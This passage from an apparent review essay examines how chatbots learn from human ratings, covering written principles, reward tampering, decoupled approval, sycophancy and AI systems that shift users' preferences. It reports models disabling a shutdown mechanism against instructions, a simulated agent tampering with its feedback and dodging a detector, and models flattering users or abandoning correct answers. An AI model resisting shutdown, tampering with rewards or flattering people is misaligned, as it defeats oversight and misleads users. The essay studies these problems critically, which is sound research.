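Giving each answer a distribution of scores preserves less of the three-answer cycle than the other methods do. If each distribution is bell-shaped with its own average and spread, the answer with the higher average always wins more than half the time, so the model can't represent a cycle. More flexible distributions can represent a weak one. Suppose A's score is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, B's to be 1, 6 or 8, and C's to be 3, 5 or 7. If the scores are independent, A beats B in five of the nine possible combinations, B beats C in five, and C beats A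 in five. With independent scores, the three win rates can't all exceed about 62%, which is below the observed 67%. All three answers have an average score of 5, so a chatbot that penalised uncertainty would choose C, whose scores vary least, even though the raters' choices don't favour C overall.

Comparisons alone may not show how wide a distribution of scores should be. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) therefore adds rough labels for the quality of each answer. Such labels could drift over time, as "both are bad" votes did. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that its score distributions are more likely to have several peaks when raters disagree more. This helps identify contested answers, but two peaks could come from two groups of people or from one person in two moods. The extra detail also achieves little if the chatbot still gives everyone the same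 answer. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes this objection to methods that recognise several acceptable answers but then select one.

### Can written principles overrule the ratings?

Developers also write down how they want their chatbots to behave. In 2022 Anthropic described a method called constitutional AI, in which a language model compares answers according to written principles, and its choices replace some human ratings. Anthropic now has a long constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI has a similar document called the Model Spec.

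Parts of these documents resemble meta-preferences. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic accepts people relying on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. It also asks Claude to lean towards respecting people's autonomy when they want to do something legal that endangers only themselves. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to push back politely when a request goes against the user's interests, but to respect their final decision. An assistant that followed either document might remind the smoker that she wants to quit, but it wouldn't secretly cancel her order.

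Ratings may conflict with the principle of leaving decisions to the user, especially since they can teach a chatbot to flatter people. Suppose the smoker asks whether to let her family lock up her cigarettes, and raters' choices give a score of 2 to an answer that decides for her and 1 to an answer that helps her decide. If the developers add 0.5 points for leaving the decision to the user, the first answer still wins, 2 to 1.5. If they add 1.5 points, the second answer wins, 2.5 to 2. But the first would win again if raters liked it enough to raise its score to 3. When the principle only adds points to a score, a high enough rating can outweigh it.

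To make the principle override the ratings, the developers would have to compare answers by the principle first and use ratings only to break ties. Benavoli and colleagues propose this kind of strict priority for instructions to shut down. Strict priority violates the continuity axiom because no improvement in ratings could justify even a tiny risk of breaking the principle. No expected-utility function can therefore represent it.

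Stating a priority also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment in which models such as GPT-5 and Grok 4 sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, either in the user's message or in the system prompt, whose instructions normally take precedence. Most models were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction was in the system prompt. The experiment tested instructions in prompts, so it is only indirect evidence about principles that developers use in training.

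Somebody also has to interpret the principles. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each rater could apply their own meaning consistently, so asking them the same question twice wouldn't reveal the problem. Language models can be inconsistent judges too. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested three models on long answers to questions and found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

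The principles are also the company's own, so they can't substitute for a particular user's meta-preferences. The smoker, for example, may want an assistant that is stricter than the company's default and refuses to order cigarettes after nine in the evening, even if she insists. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate such standards. They also object that developers treat a judgment by one standard, such as which answer is less harmful, as if it were what the rater prefers all things considered. A written principle at least makes the standard explicit.

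## What if the system changes what people want or approve of?

If developers reward an AI system for approval, the system can get more reward by doing things that people approve of or by changing what they approve of. Similarly, a system that tries to satisfy people's preferences can satisfy the ones they already have or shift them towards ones that are easier to satisfy. Either system can change people without planning to manipulate them, because training strengthens whatever behaviour comes before a high score, even if that behaviour raised the score by changing the person who gave it.

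### Why unsettled judgments are easier to shape

Suppose the smoker's assistant refuses to order cigarettes late at night, as she once told it to, and then asks her to rate the refusal out of 10. If it asks, "Did I help you keep your promise?", she says 7. If it asks, "Did I stop you from having something you wanted?", she says 3. Because her rating depends on the wording, the assistant can gain four points by choosing the first question, without treating her any better.

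Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of evidence that people's answers depend on how someone asks the question. For example, people are more likely to favour a medical treatment if they hear how many patients survive than if they hear how many die, even when the probabilities are the same. After making a choice, people also often come to like the option they chose more and the one they rejected less, especially when their original preference was weak or uncertain. A system that gets an undecided person to choose once may therefore help create the preference it later satisfies.

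People can also answer the same question differently at different times. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Every session included the same six cases twice, and 404 people completed between three and five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they departed from their usual answer to a case about 6% to 20% of the time. They were most consistent when nearly every fact favoured the same patient.

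These people's answers changed without anyone trying to influence them, so a system that could choose when to ask could sometimes get the answer it scored best on. Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or inattention. But choices alone often don't show why someone changed. Some participants took fewer facts into account as the sessions went on. A person might stop considering a patient's drinking because she has decided it is irrelevant, or because she is bored with the survey.

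### Asking about a different action

An approval-directed machine needs real ratings to learn what its overseer would approve of, but its actions may affect those ratings. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) proposed a way around this problem in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. At each step, the machine uses the same rule to pick two actions independently. It carries out the first and asks the overseer to rate the second. Training then makes the second action more or less likely, depending on her rating.

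Suppose the smoker would rate a reminder 6 and a compliment 4, but a compliment puts her in a good mood, which adds 3 to any rating she gives next. If she rates the action the machine has just taken, the compliment gets 7 and the reminder gets 6, so the machine learns to pay compliments. With decoupled approval, a machine that pays compliments half the time raises all her ratings by 1.5 on average. The reminder gets 7.5 and the compliment 5.5, which is the same gap as between her real ratings. In general:

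observed rating = real rating of the action asked about + effect of the action taken

The machine picks the two actions independently, so the last term is the same on average whichever action it asks about, and doesn't affect the comparison. Uesato and colleagues proved that, under this assumption, one version of their method learns on average as if nothing had interfered with the ratings.

The experiment tested the method in a simulated world where an agent collected apples. The simulation recorded feedback to the agent as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push. An episode counted as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed greatly from the real feedback.

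| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average real score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary training on feedback that the agent couldn't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

Using approval, even without decoupling, produced most of the improvement. An agent that considers only the rating of its next action has no reason to look for the blocks, though it still pushed them when it came across them. Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent with nothing to gain from it. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, which the detector often missed.

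These results are less reassuring about cases where people give the ratings, because here the ratings came from a program that could already do the task. The agent could corrupt the record of a rating but couldn't change the judgment behind it.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledged that their guarantee fails for "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise their own ratings. Suppose compliments make the smoker fonder of compliments, adding 5 to her rating of them without changing her rating of reminders. If the machine compliments her a fraction q of the time, her average rating of compliments is 4 + 5q, compared with 6 for reminders. When q is below 40%, training makes compliments rarer. Above 40%, it makes them more common, which raises their rating further. Uesato and colleagues suspected that decoupling might still work if such actions were rare enough at the start, but they did not prove it.

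The idea of training each step on approval reappeared in 2025 in Google DeepMind's MONA. Decoupling is harder to apply to chatbots, because a rater must read an answer to judge it, and the answer can influence her as she reads. A persuasive answer is then a self-aggrandizing action. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, warn that training on such judgments may teach a chatbot to win raters over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

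### Do chatbots tell people what they want to hear?

AI researchers call this habit sycophancy and have found it often. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests from 2025 in which models answering medical and mathematical questions were sycophantic in 58.2% of cases. In 14.7% of cases, they switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after the user disagreed. A model can also yield to a user who is right, which may account for much of the difference between the two figures. *PARROT* (2025) describes a test of 11 models on 10,404 queries. When people asked for advice, the models affirmed them far more than other humans did and often endorsed moral claims that contradicted each other.

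The user's wording affects how much a model agrees. *SWAY* (2026) found in controlled experiments that models were much more sycophantic in response to statements than to questions, and more still when the user wrote in the first person. So the smoker is more likely to get agreement if she writes, "I think one cigarette won't hurt," than if she asks whether one cigarette would hurt. She half believes each answer, and a sycophantic chatbot will strengthen whichever one she happens to express.

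People like being flattered by a model. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants had more trust in a sycophantic model's competence and morality. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reviews experiments in which agreeable models made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. People also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic, and were more willing to use the model again. *SWAY* adds that people can become more confident this way without getting closer to the truth. A developer who looked only at user satisfaction would see the flattery as an improvement.

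It is less clear how much of this comes from training on human ratings. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared the answers people preferred with those they rejected in three datasets, including Chatbot Arena's. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied in size between datasets. The largest differences were often in cases where agreement was appropriate. So training on ratings doesn't always encourage flattery, but even a slight preference for it can matter, because training pushes a chatbot towards whatever raises its score.

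Flattery mostly confirms what people already think, but it can also persuade them to think something new. *SWAY* cites 2026 studies by Blandfort and colleagues and by Rabby and colleagues in which sycophantic answers from models changed people's moral decisions, even when the answers were presented as neutral reasoning. A system can also influence people without making an argument. Kanwal and Tran describe an older experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, in which changing the posts people saw changed the emotions they expressed.

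### Which version of a person should judge?

So far the system has changed a person's ratings. It may also change what she wants, and her later approval will then be sincere. Carroll and colleagues built a model for this case, in which the reward function isn't fixed. It depends on the person's state of mind, θ, and an action can change θ as well as the state of the world, s:

(s, θ) → (s′, θ′), with each step scored by some R_θ

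One action can therefore get different scores from different versions of the same person, and the designer has to decide which version's score counts.

In one example, Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge makes her energetic, and she then scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. Whenever the trainer leaves her alone, she becomes tired again. The table compares nudging her every day with never nudging her.

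| Whose scores count | Two days: never / always nudge | Three days: never / always nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Diana as she is at the start | 20 / −200 | 30 / −300 |
| Diana as she is each day | 20 / 0 | 30 / 100 |
| Diana as she is at the end | 20 / 200 | 30 / 300 |

The trainer should leave her alone if we judge by her initial preferences, but nudge her if we judge by her final ones. If we judge each day by her preferences on that day, the answer depends on how far ahead the trainer plans. The first nudge does more harm than good over two days, but over three days she is energetic for long enough to make up for it. Carroll and colleagues proved a general version of this result for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and the change between them is irreversible. If the person would score her life higher on average after the change than she ever could without it, then a system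 that counts her current satisfaction and plans far enough ahead will change her.

Shorter plans don't always help. In another of their examples, a website can show people clickbait, which they enjoy at the time but which makes them distrust the site's later recommendations. A system that plans only one step ahead chooses the clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it.

Another person, Bob, has the same scores as Diana. He doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if a website shows them to him, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. Most people would probably let the trainer nudge Diana but object to the website converting Bob. A rule based only on the scores can't give both answers, because it has to treat the two cases the same way.

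Using initial preferences would protect Bob only if the system met him before he had seen any conspiracy theories. If he already believed in them, the system would have to keep him believing, and win him back if he ever changed his mind. Using initial preferences also doesn't prevent the system from changing people. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his initial preferences would push him to become a poet and keep him one, however unhappy it made him.

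Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules of this kind and found that each either risked unwanted influence or was too cautious. The most cautious rule allows the system to act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as the result of doing nothing. That protects Bob, but it leaves Diana on the couch, because the tired Diana objects to nudges. Kanwal and Tran criticise the rule for recommending inaction in most real situations. Carroll and colleagues accept that it may often do so, and suggest that designers who find no acceptable action should ask whether to build the system at all.

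### Can meta-preferences settle which influence is legitimate?

Meta-preferences can distinguish Diana from Bob. Even when she is tired, Diana may wish somebody would get her moving, whereas Bob does not wish somebody would convert him. The model's scores leave this out because they record what each version of a person thinks of an action, not what she thinks of changing from one version into the other. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest letting reward functions score such changes directly.

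Franklin and colleagues would use meta-preferences to help separate permissible change from manipulation, drawing on several existing standards. Under one, influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. Under another, subliminal influence is objectionable because the person can't correctly understand why she has the resulting preference. By either standard, an assistant may tell the smoker what cigarettes do to her lungs but may not hide messages in her music. Most students in Arad and Rubinstein's study of food labels and background music seem to share that view.

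But an AI system can change meta-preferences too. Suppose the smoker is at first willing to be persuaded by facts but not by scare stories. Her assistant tells her scare stories anyway. After six months she has quit, and she now thinks that frightening people is a fine way to help them. She approves of what the assistant did only if we go by her final meta-preferences rather than her initial ones, so Diana's problem arises for meta-preferences as well. Asking how she would like her meta-preferences to change only moves the problem up another level, because the assistant may have influenced that answer too.

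Kanwal and Tran propose treating meta-preferences as limits on what a system may do to a person while trying to make her life go well. One limit, "reflective endorsement", requires that she doesn't regret the result later. The scare stories pass this test because they changed the person who looks back. Another limit, "inner coherence", requires that her immediate wants, goals, identity and values don't conflict too much. An assistant could meet this limit by removing the smoker's craving or by talking her out of her wish to quit. Kanwal and Tran would have her everyday choices serve her deeper commitments, which favours quitting. However, some of their suggested measures of conflict are symmetrical, so they would show the same improvement whether she lost the craving or the wish to quit.

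Relying on initial meta-preferences has the opposite problem. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses his unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that relied on that initial judgment would encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them without the chatbot.

So meta-preferences can't settle the question by themselves, and those stated before and after a change have different weaknesses. The smoker may have been mistaken in what she said before she had an assistant, but the assistant can't have influenced it. Her later judgment is better informed, but the assistant may have shaped it. Allowing only changes that people approve of both before and after would rule out the alarming cases. It would also rule out some changes that people are later glad of, such as those prompted by a therapist's challenge to a belief that Charlie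 had wanted to keep.

### Helping a smoker want to quit

Suppose the smoker tells her assistant, "Help me to stop wanting cigarettes." She is asking it to change her preferences, so a safeguard has to allow this help without letting the assistant give her whichever preferences are easiest to satisfy.

The simplest safeguard is to forbid the system from changing what people want. One of Carroll and colleagues' eight rules does this by requiring a person's preferences to develop just as they would have without the system. But this would make an assistant useless to a smoker who wants help losing her desire to smoke, since any success would break the rule. A narrower version lets the assistant make changes she has asked for, but never rewards it for how satisfied she is afterwards. Otherwise, it could earn more reward by soothing her worries about smoking, which could make her content by the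 evening, than by helping her through weeks of miserable withdrawal.

*Constructive Alignment* also suggests limiting how much an assistant may change a person's preferences, which it calls "bounded influence". Designers estimate how her preferences would have developed under some baseline, such as life without the assistant, and then cap how far the assistant may move her from it, both in a single step and in total. The total cap would catch an assistant that increased the pressure on her so gradually that she accepted every step. But if she asks the assistant to help her stop craving cigarettes, that change also counts toward the cap, as much as an equally large change she would hate, because she would probably have gone on craving them under the baseline. The cap works better if it applies only to preferences she didn't ask the assistant to change, such as her trust in her doctor or her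 reliance on the assistant.

Another safeguard is to record her judgments before the assistant starts work. Designers could describe several methods to her and ask which she accepts. They shouldn't rely on a single answer. In the harder kidney cases, people departed from their usual answer 20% of the time on average. If she does the same, asking three times and taking the majority reduces the chance of recording an unusual answer from 20% to about 10%, provided her answers are independent (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104). Repetition doesn't correct for a leading question, so the designers would also have to vary the wording. If her answer changes with the wording, she has no settled view for the assistant to act on, and it should choose a method that she accepts under every wording.

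Consent has to cover the kind of change as well as the goal. A smoker may want to learn to turn cigarettes down but not want to take a drug that removes her craving. She might agree to the drug only because an AI assistant described it attractively, so the person or system that asks for her consent should have nothing to gain if she agrees.

She may also withdraw her consent in the middle of a craving, as she might with the friend who hid her cigarettes. She could decide in advance that any change to her consent takes effect the next morning, as long as the assistant does nothing in the meantime that she can't undo. This rule works for reminders and delayed orders, but not for a vaccine that makes cigarettes unpleasant for years. She has to be firm in her agreement before she takes the vaccine, because it would be too late if she regretted it afterwards, and any approval she felt then might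 be an effect of the vaccine.

With these safeguards, the assistant could give her true information, remind her of her reasons for quitting and help her avoid the places where she usually smokes. It would be open about what it was doing, and she could stop it by the next day. Someone who had never used the assistant could later ask her whether she was glad of the change.

Suppose she had asked, "Help me to stop feeling guilty about smoking." She could choose the method beforehand, give the same answer however the question was worded and be glad afterwards. This request passes every test the first one passed. A designer who wants the assistant to grant the first request but refuse the second is relying on a judgment about her health that doesn't come from her meta-preferences. If the assistant refuses, it should tell her why, because hiding the reason would be another way of steering her.
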